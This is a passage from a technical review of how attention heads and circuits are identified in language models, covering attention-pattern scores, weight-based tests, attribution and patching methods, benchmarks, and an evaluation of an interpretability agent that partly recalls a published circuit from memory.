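A second convention compares a head's attention with an even spread. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines

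selectivity = attention to the target positions / (1/(n − k))

where n is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. A head needs a selectivity of 30 to belong to any class, 50 to enter the induction circuit and 100 to enter the previous-token circuit. With 256 tokens and one target, a selectivity of 50 corresponds to an attention weight of about 0.20. The formula cannot give more than 255 in that case, yet Xu reports a previous-token head with a selectivity of 27,776. The calculation probably divided by the attention that the head actually gives to other positions. A head with 0.99 of its weight on the target would then have a selectivity of about 25,000, and a selectivity of 50 would correspond to a weight of about 0.16.

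The threshold makes a large difference to the list. These are the numbers of induction heads that different rules select from the 128 heads in Pythia 1B:

| Rule | Heads selected |
|---|---|
| More selective than 99% of results for random target positions | 33 |
| Selectivity of at least 10 | 11 |
| Selectivity of at least 30 | 6 |
| Selectivity of at least 50 | 3 |
| Top 2% of scores | 2 or 3 |

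Xu chose the threshold of 50 on a smaller model, Pythia 410M, and then checked it by ablation. In Pythia 1B, the three heads above 50 accounted for 94% of the full ablation effect on an induction task. In OLMo 1B, a threshold of 100, which selects only two heads, would have been enough. However, before ablation, Pythia 1B solved only 4.05% of the test items and OLMo 1B only 1.00%, so the ablation percentages describe the loss of a very small ability.

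A head can also fit several templates. Many heads in trained models give most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains, a pattern called an attention sink. When each head receives only its best-fitting label, at least 70% of heads in some of Xu's models fall into this class. Using a single label hides heads that also attend to induction targets, so Xu recommends screening all heads for the pattern of interest, whatever their best label. Labels can also depend on where in the text the researcher measures attention. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, seven of nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five positions Xu tested.

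The elbow rule looks for a bend in the sorted scores. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, draw a straight line from the highest score to the lowest and find the rank at which the curve is furthest from it, looking only within the top 20% of heads. They combine this rank with two fixed thresholds:

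K = max(min(K_elbow, K₀.₁), K₀.₃)

K is the number of heads kept, and K₀.₁ and K₀.₃ are the numbers of heads scoring above 0.1 and 0.3. For instance, if the elbow is at rank 8, with 20 heads above 0.1 and 10 above 0.3, K is 10. In fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 Small, this procedure selected 24 to 26 induction heads. The top-2% rule would select about three, and the hand-validated circuit contains four.

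### Detectors for roles in a task

The repeated-sequence test has no names in it, so it cannot find name movers or S-inhibition heads. For these, researchers measure attention on IOI prompts. In the study that ablated such heads in three models with about a billion parameters each, Xu scored candidate name movers at the last token by

name-mover ratio = attention to "Mary" / the larger of the attentions to the two "John" positions

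For S-inhibition heads, Xu inverted the ratio and required it to be at least 2, with at least 0.1 of the head's attention on one of the "John" positions. Xu then ranked the heads that passed by that attention. The minimum weight matters because a head that barely attends to either name can still have a high ratio. For example, weights of 0.004 and 0.0005 give the same ratio as 0.4 and 0.05.

The five best candidates in one model can also fit the template much less well than those in another. The highest name-mover ratio was 19.93 in Pythia 1B, for L13H1, and 4.25 in OLMo 1B. Even the fifth head on the Pythia list had a higher ratio, 4.66, than any head in OLMo.

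These ratios cannot distinguish heads that have similar attention patterns but different outputs. In GPT-2 Small, a search by attention would group the name movers with the negative name movers. The S-inhibition template could similarly match L9H7, a backup name mover, because Wang and colleagues found that it attends mainly to the second "John", as S-inhibition heads do.

### Reading a head's weights

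A head's output weights can show what it would write without running the model on a prompt. The copy score that Wang and colleagues used for name movers is one such test. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the idea to many operations with a method called MAPS. For each head they compute

M = E · W · U

where E holds the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), W combines the head's value and output matrices, and U is the unembedding matrix. In most models they also pass the embeddings through the first MLP. Each row of M belongs to a token the head might attend to, and lists how strongly the head would then promote every token in the vocabulary.

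To test for an operation, Elhelo and Geva collect pairs of tokens that express it, such as France and Paris for "country to capital". A head's score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the k highest entries in the first token's row of M. They use k = 10 for most operations and k = 1 for copying names, except in Llama models, whose larger vocabularies often have several tokens for one word. A head counts as implementing the operation if it scores at least 15%. With the 43 country-capital pairs available for GPT-2, a head needs at least seven hits. To test for suppression, they reverse the sign of M.

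Random weights seldom reach the 15% threshold. Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread. In GPT-2 XL, only five of the 1,200 random matrices reached the threshold for any operation, compared with 250 of the trained heads. No random matrix reached it in the five other models.

Ablation experiments also tested whether the selected heads matter. In Pythia 12B, ablating 75 heads with high country-to-capital scores reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while ablating 75 random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. Other cases were less clear. Ablating 154 noun-to-pronoun heads in Llama-3.1 70B did not change accuracy on that task, although the weights show that these heads can promote the right pronouns.

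On GPT-2 Small, MAPS identified all three name movers as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors, a distinction that cannot be drawn from attention patterns. It also found 25 heads with similar operations that earlier work had not reported. These heads could copy or suppress a name if they attended to it, but MAPS does not use the query and key matrices, so it cannot predict whether they will. They are therefore not necessarily false positives or missing members of the circuit. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation between a head's name-copying score and its actual output was 0.97 when the researchers forced the head to attend only to the name, and 0.70 with the head's normal attention.

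MAPS also detects only operations that pairs of tokens can express. Elhelo and Geva warn that it would miss features that encode position, and that it covers early layers poorly. Both limits apply to the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, which are in layers 0 and 3 and pass on information about position.

### What a high score leaves open

An induction score of 0.6 means that, on repeated random tokens, the head gives an average of 60% of its attention to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. A MAPS score of 60% means that the head's weights would promote the right target for 60% of the tested tokens if the head attended to the source. Both scores measure properties of the head, but neither establishes that the model uses the head for a particular task, or what the head does in that task.

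The repeated-sequence test can find heads that take part in a task without showing what they do in it. In GPT-2 Small, the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 score highly on this test and raise the logit of the token that comes next. Wang and colleagues found that in IOI sentences such as the Mary-and-John prompt, these heads supply the position of the first "John". The usual account of induction heads predicts that they copy the word after it, but that word is "went", which would not help to produce "Mary".

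Attention patterns can also understate a head's role in a task. Wang and colleagues included L5H8 for its effect on the S-inhibition heads, but it gives less than 0.1 of its attention to the word after the first "John" on IOI prompts.

### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether heads with high induction scores matter for few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. Induction heads had been a leading explanation for this ability because such prompts contain repetition. A rival explanation is that the ability depends on function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task and can make the model perform it without any examples.

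The study covered seven Pythia models, the four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt picked induction heads by attention, using 1,000 repeated sequences with T = 50. They picked function-vector heads by effect, in three steps:

1. Record the head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples of a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
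3. Insert the recorded average into the run on the shuffled prompt, and measure how much more strongly the model predicts the right answer.

A head's score is f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y], where p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a := ā means replacing the head's output with its average, and f(…)[y] is the model's output for the right answer y. The scores come from 26 tasks and the ablation results from 19 others, with 100 prompts per task.

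The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Some of the zeros are weak evidence that the two groups are distinct. Four of the models have 144 heads or fewer, so their lists contain at most three heads, and a single shared head would be an overlap of at least 33%. The full rankings also show a connection between the groups. In most models, function-vector heads are at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads rank similarly high for function-vector score.

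This correlation affects the ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt replaced the top heads' outputs with their averages, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the test without heads that might belong to both groups, ablating only induction heads outside the top 2% by function-vector score and function-vector heads outside the top 2% by induction score. In models above one billion parameters, removing these induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing the function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The gap between the two groups widened with model size, and in the smallest model, Pythia 70M, their effects were similar.

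The heads' induction scores were similar across model sizes, and their function-vector scores had no clear relation to size. Llama 2 7B, for example, had very low function-vector scores although it was one of the largest models. A researcher who compared only the scores would therefore have missed the shift in importance that the ablations showed.

The outcome also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Earlier work on induction heads measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

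The main test favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for improving answers on few-shot tasks and then tested them on other few-shot tasks. They chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens, so a smaller effect on few-shot accuracy is less surprising. Using separate tasks for selection and testing guards against overfitting but does not remove this advantage. The results are good evidence that the induction score is a poor guide to which heads few-shot accuracy depends on in larger models. They are weaker evidence that induction plays no part, because the exclusion rule leaves intact the heads that score highly on both measures.

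The division between induction heads and function-vector heads is also less clear when heads are tracked through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

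Heads selected by their effects may not form a uniform group either. In three Pythia models, Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, selected heads that respond to the answers in the examples. Some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Ablating the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. On one task in Pythia 410M, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability advantage of the right answer by 0.25 and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, but removing both left it almost unchanged. Wang's selection method kept heads with effects in either direction, whereas ranking by the function-vector score favours those that help.

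### Overlap with causally important heads

Li and colleagues compared detected induction heads with causally important heads in four models, each fine-tuned on six datasets. They used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, took the top 400, and counted a head as important if it was at either end of one of them. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The overlap ranged from zero, for Llama 2 7B on three datasets, to 16.66%, for GPT-2 Small on the question-answering dataset CoQA.

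These percentages look very low, but the lists differ so much in length that the overlap could never be high. For GPT-2 Small on CoQA, 24 heads are on the induction list and 109 on the causal list, so even if every induction head were important, the overlap would be only 22%. Working back from the reported figures gives the number of shared heads, which can be compared with the number expected if the 24 to 26 induction heads were a random draw from the model's 144:

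| Dataset (GPT-2 Small) | Induction heads | Important heads | Overlap | Shared heads | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (sentiment) | 26 | 101 | 8.54% | 10 | 18.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 24 | 80 | 1.96% | 2 | 13.3 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 24 | 98 | 12.96% | 14 | 16.3 |
| CoQA (questions) | 24 | 109 | 16.66% | 19 | 18.2 |
| KDE4 (translation) | 24 | 99 | 7.89% | 9 | 16.5 |
| Tatoeba (translation) | 24 | 93 | 7.33% | 8 | 15.5 |

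On CoQA, 19 of the 24 induction heads are important, but so are about three quarters of all heads in the model. On the other five datasets, induction heads are less likely to be important than heads in general. This pattern fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that question answering, which requires finding an answer in a passage, uses induction heads more than sentiment classification does. It does not show that a high induction score makes a head more likely to be important for any of these tasks.

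Li and colleagues checked the causal list by patching all 400 connections together, which cut GPT-2 Small's performance on SQuAD by 80%. Patching 400 random connections cut it by 55%. This supports the set of connections as a whole, but the test did not measure what each head contributes, and a head is listed if it touches just one of the connections.

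## Selecting heads by estimated effect, and how well this recovers hand-validated circuits

Li and colleagues used effect-based selection to list important heads, estimating how much each connection in a model affects the output. This avoids the main weakness of detecting heads by their attention patterns, because a head scores highly only if changing it changes the answer or is estimated to do so. However, the method takes a lot of computation because a model has many more connections than heads.

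Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections, or edges, in GPT-2 Small. There are so many because every component can read what any earlier component wrote to the residual stream, and each head does so separately for its queries, keys and values. A head in layer l, counted from zero, therefore has 3 × (1 + 13l) incoming edges: three from the token embeddings and three from each of the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) in every earlier layer. The remaining edges go into the MLPs and the final output. Counted the same way, GPT-2 XL has about 2.2 million edges, 69 times as many as GPT-2 Small, but only eight times as many heads.

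### Searching backwards from the output

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the whole model and removes edges. The researcher supplies a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt on which the task does not arise, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works as follows:

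1. Take the components in order, from the output back to the input.
2. For each component, take its incoming edges one at a time, and replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the resulting output distribution is from the full model's.
4. If this distance has grown by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier removals still in place.

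The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(G‖H) = Σ P_G(w) · log(P_G(w) / P_H(w))

where P_G(w) and P_H(w) are the probabilities that the full model G and the reduced model H give to the next token w. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. An edge goes if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

Because removals accumulate, the order of testing can affect the result. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can supply the answer, and τ is 0.05. Removing A's edge first raises the divergence by only 0.01, so ACDC drops that edge. Removing B's edge as well would raise the divergence by 0.60, so ACDC keeps B's edge. In the opposite order, ACDC would keep A's edge and drop B's. Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, and the order changed the result on one of their tasks.

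For the IOI task, they used 50 prompts from a single template, three-name prompts as the corrupted versions, and a threshold of 0.0575. ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found:

precision = heads found that are in the hand circuit / all heads found = 9/9 = 100%

recall = heads found that are in the hand circuit / all heads in the hand circuit = 9/26 = 35%

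Nine heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would all belong to the hand circuit about once in 18 million draws, so the agreement is not luck. However, the nine heads come from only three of the seven classes. Conmy and colleagues list these classes as previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, but elsewhere in the paper they say that the circuit contains no previous-token heads.

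Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 added both previous-token heads and negative name movers, but also heads outside the hand circuit, such as L9H2 and L11H11. The negative name movers are particularly hard to find because they work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC preserve the logit difference instead of the output distribution, it did not find these heads at any threshold. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, which counts as an improvement, so ACDC does not keep the head. KL divergence grows when the output moves in either direction, but ACDC detects the change only at a very low threshold.

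Two choices by the researcher, the measure and the replacement value, had a large effect on agreement with the hand circuit. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and summarised how well it separated the hand circuit's edges from the rest. On their scale, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is what chance would give:

| Replacement for a removed edge | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
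| Value from a three-name prompt | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Zero | 0.539 | 0.447 |

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the model at least once for each edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · ∇ᵥL

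Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, and L is a loss, such as the negated logit difference. The gradient ∇ᵥL is the rate at which the loss changes as v's input changes. The score multiplies the change in u's output by this rate. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, which can include edges from negative name movers.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with an edge's activation. Suppose the logit difference rises by 2 for each unit of activation up to 1, and is flat beyond that. If the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge lowers the logit difference by 2. But the slope at an activation of 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

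Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, computes

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k from 1 to m

where x and x′ are the token embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of steps. If the activation in the example moves evenly from 0 to 2 over five steps, the slope is 2 at the first two points (0.4 and 0.8) and zero at the other three. The average slope is 0.8, which gives an effect of 1.6, much closer to the true value of 2.

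Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP but is still far faster than patching every edge. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as the loss. EAP cannot, because on the original prompt the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, and so is the gradient.

They then compared both estimates with real patching of every edge in GPT-2 Small, on six tasks. EAP-IG's correlation with the patching scores was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower. But EAP matched the overall ranking of edges better. EAP-IG matched the ranking better only among roughly the top 50 edges, though those matter most when a researcher builds a small circuit.

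To see what the errors cost, they built circuits from each set of scores and measured

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is now the circuit's performance, and b and b′ are the full model's performance on the original and corrupted prompts. A circuit that matches the model scores 1. On the IOI task, circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when the loss was based on the logit difference. The approximations therefore lose something on the very task for which a hand circuit exists. Using KL divergence as the loss avoided most of this gap.

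Even real patching scores can miss backup heads, because each test leaves the rest of the model intact.

### Methods for larger models

AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects two further errors in gradient estimates. The first occurs when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. A tiny change to the head's query then barely affects the attention pattern, although replacing the query could redirect it completely. AtP* therefore recomputes the attention weights with the replaced query or key. The second error occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, which leaves an unreliable estimate close to zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass with one layer's contribution blocked at a time, so that the cancellation doesn't affect every estimate. The largest model in the study was Pythia 12B.

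Edge pruning treats the search as a training problem. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, leave the model's weights unchanged and give each edge a trainable value z between 0 and 1. The input to component i becomes

Σⱼ (zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ)

where yⱼ and ỹⱼ are component j's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts. Training pushes the values towards 0 or 1, keeps the output close to the full model's and penalises the number of edges that remain. Since it adjusts all edges together, the value of one edge can depend on which others are present, which is not true of EAP scores.

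On a version of the IOI task with 30 templates, edge pruning found circuits in GPT-2 Small with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at the same faithfulness. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied it to CodeLlama 13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and found two circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with examples. Each matched the full model's performance with less than 0.04% of its edges, or about 1,550. The edges they shared made up 62.7% of the smaller circuit. The CodeLlama results show that a very small part of a large model can be enough for a task, but there were no hand labels to check the heads against.

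### Comparisons with the hand circuit

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that runs many discovery algorithms in a common format. They compared six on GPT-2 Small, using the same 256 IOI prompts to find each circuit. For each algorithm, they took the 15 highest-scoring components and counted how many were on a list of 15 heads from the hand circuit. They also measured faithfulness twice, once with the rest of the model patched from corrupted prompts and once with the rest set to zero:

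| Algorithm | Known heads in top 15 | Faithfulness (patching) | Faithfulness (zero ablation) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.000 | 0.217 | 140 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.208 | 0.039 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.490 | 0.709 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.894 | 1.000 | 25 |

EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that follows a path adapted to the model instead of a straight line between the two prompts. IBCircuit learns a mask over components, much as edge pruning learns one over edges. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks the relevant part through the model.

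Fifteen components drawn at random from the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs would include 1.4 of the known heads on average, so ACDC did barely better than chance. In the original study, all nine heads it returned were correct. Seth and colleagues attribute the low score to their procedure, which requires a fixed number of components, whereas ACDC returns a set of edges whose size depends on the threshold. A low overlap can therefore result from how a researcher turns an algorithm's output into a list of heads.

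The overlap column covers only the top 15 components, while the faithfulness column covers circuits that keep 70% of the model, or about 109 components. CD-T's circuit may well contain many of the known heads lower in its ranking, so its result does not show that a faithful circuit can avoid them altogether. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLPs, which cannot match a list that contains only attention heads. Ranking MLPs highly is not necessarily a mistake, since the IOI task also depends on them.

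Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S³martCirc*, reached a less favourable result for attribution methods. Their method learns how likely each component is to be unimportant, to pass information on or to transform it. Training alternates between finding the important components and deciding which of the last two roles each one has. They measured what share of the hand-validated IOI circuit each method recovered when it selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 components. Only activation patching came close to S³martCirc. Attribution patching, with or without integrated gradients, recovered much less.

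CircuitKIT treats each MLP as one component, whereas Zheng and colleagues treat each MLP neuron as a separate component, which raises the number of candidates in GPT-2 Small from 156 to about 37,000. Because Zheng and colleagues rank heads alongside thousands of neurons, the algorithms' recovery rates are not comparable between the two studies.

Zheng and colleagues also ablated the components that each method selected and measured how far accuracy on the IOI task fell, averaged over three runs:

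| Method | Components ablated | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| S³martCirc | 76 | 96.0% |
| Activation patching | 39 | 70.7% |
| Attribution patching | 48 | 12.7% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 38 | 0.2% |
| Pruning, adapted to components | 38 | 0% |
| Random selection | 77 | 0% |

S³martCirc found components that the model needs, though its circuit was almost twice the size of the one from activation patching. Random selection is a weak comparison because a random draw of 77 components from this pool would include at least one attention head less than a third of the time. Pruning selects a circuit that can perform the task when the rest of the model is corrupted. Removing that circuit may reduce performance only slightly if other components can also perform the task.

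Activation patching did well in both of these tests but takes a lot of compute. On Qwen 3 1.7B, Zheng and colleagues completed only one of the three activation patching runs within their 48-hour limit.

### Overlap and faithfulness can come apart

A discovered circuit can share most of its components with a circuit from earlier work and still be unfaithful, though researchers often judged discovery methods by this overlap until 2024. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the IOI hand circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year, a circuit that met the same condition had a faithfulness of 51%.

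A circuit can include the right heads and still fail because it lacks the edges that carry information to them. On a test of subject–verb agreement, EAP missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP. Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, although they shared many components with circuits found by real patching.

Hanna and colleagues also tested each task's circuit on other tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, the overlap between two circuits' components had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness, but it was a poor guide for pairs with moderate overlap. For example, the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and the circuit for naming a country's capital had an overlap of 0.58, measured as components in both divided by components in either. Because this measure is the same in both directions, it could not show that the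 category circuit would achieve a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task while the capitals circuit would achieve only 0.2 on the category task.

Conversely, a faithful circuit can leave out part of the mechanism, as the 13-head version of the IOI circuit did. Some of Hanna and colleagues' most faithful circuits may also have left out components that work against the right answer. A method can therefore do well on either faithfulness or overlap without doing well on the other.

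### What merging token positions hides

Wang and colleagues assigned each head a role at a particular place in the sentence. Most automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all positions, then include it at every position or at none. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identified two resulting errors. An edge that scores +4 at one position and −4 at another totals zero and is left out, although it matters at both. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions totals 10 and outranks an edge that scores 8 at the only position where it is needed for the task.

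They measured both errors on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small by ranking the edges with and without each kind of merging:

| Comparison of rankings | Difference in top 1% of edges | Difference between samples of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that can cancel, against absolute scores | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Sum over positions, against highest position | 17.5% | 3.6% |

The last column shows how much a ranking changes when only the prompts differ. The top 1% contains about 325 edges, so about 55 of them change depending on how positions are treated.

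Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the links through which a head moves information from one position to another. To do this, it recomputes the head's output with a single query, key or value taken from the corrupted prompt, and multiplies the change by the gradient at the head's output:

score = (z*ₕ − zₕ)ᵀ · ∇ₕM

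where zₕ and z*ₕ are the head's original and recomputed outputs and M is the measure of performance. On the Greater-Than task, PEAP's circuits were as faithful as those from ordinary EAP with far fewer edges.

PEAP requires matching positions across prompts. This is easy when all prompts have the same template, but harder when phrases differ in length, as with "war" (one token) and "Black Plague" (at least two). Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each span. A language model can write and apply these labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. The choice of spans still determines which differences between positions the method can detect.

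Merging positions also makes overlap with the IOI circuit less informative, because a method that selects L0H1 is counted as finding a duplicate-token head even if it selected L0H1 because that head contributes to the model's errors at another position.

### Judging methods where no hand circuit exists

For most models and tasks, researchers can only check whether a circuit behaves like the model, whether it beats other circuits of the same size, and whether the search returns it again on new prompts. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the IOI task in six models and reported all of these:

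| Model | Faithfulness (patching) | Faithfulness (zero ablation) | Performance relative to random circuit | Overlap between repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 2.1 times | 0.803 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 3.4 times | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 7.2 times | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 1.2 times | 0.812 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | not defined | 0.856 |
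| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 0.977 | 1.000 | 3.2 times | 0.879 |

The ratio for Qwen is undefined because the random circuit's logit difference was zero or negative. The method works about equally well in all six models by the patching measure, but by zero ablation it works perfectly in Phi-2 and poorly in Gemma. A researcher comparing models could reach opposite conclusions depending on which column they used. Each circuit also contains 70% of its model's components, which makes high scores easier to achieve. Two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54.

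The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, gives methods a common test. Its circuit track covers four tasks, including IOI, and language models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and draws a curve through the results. The area under the curve measures how well the circuits perform the task. The area between the curve and a constant value of 1 measures how closely they match the model's behavior, including the effects of any components that work against the right answer. In the benchmark's first results, attribution methods and learned masks did best. A high score does not show that a method has found the right heads, because nobody knows the full circuit in these models.

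Researchers can know the full circuit if they build the model themselves. Tracr, a compiler, turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the program determines which edges matter. Conmy et al. and Bhaskar et al. both used two such models. One reverses a list and has a circuit of 15 edges. The other computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x" and has a circuit of 10 edges. Edge pruning recovered both circuits exactly.

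ACDC also recovered both exactly, but only when it replaced removed edges with zero. When it used values from corrupted inputs instead, it scored 0.200 for reversing lists and 0.679 for proportions, on the scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 Small, ACDC agreed less with the IOI circuit when it used zero (0.539) than when it used corrupted values (0.869). A researcher who chose the settings on compiled models would therefore have chosen the wrong ones for GPT-2 Small. Compiled models also have only a few layers and almost none of the interaction effects that complicate circuits in trained models.

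InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a set of small transformers trained so that their internal computation follows a circuit the researchers chose. Because the weights are learned, they resemble an ordinary model's more than Tracr's do, but the correct edges are still known. MIB includes one of these models and scores methods on how well they separate the circuit's edges from the rest. This tests whether a method can find a circuit known to be complete, but not whether circuits in large language models are equally easy to separate from everything else.

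### A published circuit as an answer key

The IOI circuit is a less exact standard than the precision and recall figures suggest. Conmy and colleagues warn that hand circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. Wang and colleagues had mostly described links between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues built their 1,041-edge reference version by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next. Omitting an edge can therefore lower a method's recall even if nobody has tested that edge individually.

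An automatic search can also correct a circuit found by hand. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, ACDC found five of the heads that researchers had identified by hand, as well as L1H0, which was not in their main circuit. They had added L1H0 later because it improved performance, but they did not know how it was connected. ACDC showed where it fit in the circuit. ACDC also left out L0H2 and L0H4, which did not matter on these prompts. Strict scoring against the original list would have counted L1H0 as a false positive and L0H2 and L0H4 as misses.

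Reusing the same circuit creates another problem. Zheng and colleagues varied two settings of S³martCirc and measured how much of the IOI circuit it recovered. Recovery rose with the number of training steps devoted to assigning roles, and was highest when matching the model's output had three times the weight of predicting the right answer. Such a test helps researchers understand a method, but if they choose settings because they recover these heads, a high score on the same heads is no longer independent evidence, and the settings may not suit another model.

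An AI agent tested on a published circuit may have seen the explanation in its training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and tested it on six published circuits. The agent received the list of components in each circuit and had to work out what each one does. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, convert intermediate activations into predicted words, and write its own prompts. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that read a fixed set of results once and could not run experiments.

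Haklay and colleagues then prompted Claude to describe the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results. It listed the three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads, all four induction heads and both previous-token heads. It also listed the three duplicate-token heads, but wrongly added L1H4 and L2H2 to that class. Claude had not reported recognising the task during the experiments, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so researchers could easily have missed that it could recall the circuit.

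To see how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Accuracy changed little up to an α of 0.7 and fell substantially beyond that, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. Scores may have stayed stable at lower noise levels because Claude relied on memory or because it recognised the pattern in the real results despite the noise. The study supplied the circuit's heads, so it did not test whether agents can find them. An agent asked to find them could produce most of the IOI list from memory, so its success on GPT-2 Small would be weak evidence that it can find heads in a model nobody has labelled.

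Published labels still need checking when the circuits are unfamiliar. Earlier researchers had labelled L2H6 in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues examined 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so it would have been unfair to count the agent's answer as an error.

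They also proposed a test that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they exchanged the matrices that determine where the heads attend, and separately those that determine what the heads write, and averaged the resulting changes in the output. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer, on this measure, to others in their own group than to heads in other groups. For the IOI circuit, the score was 0.21 for Wang and colleagues' groups, 0.03 on average for the agent's groups and −0.28 for random groups. The published groups therefore have some support that does not depend on human judgement. However, the test compares only heads already on the list, so it cannot detect a missing head or show that a group's description is correct.

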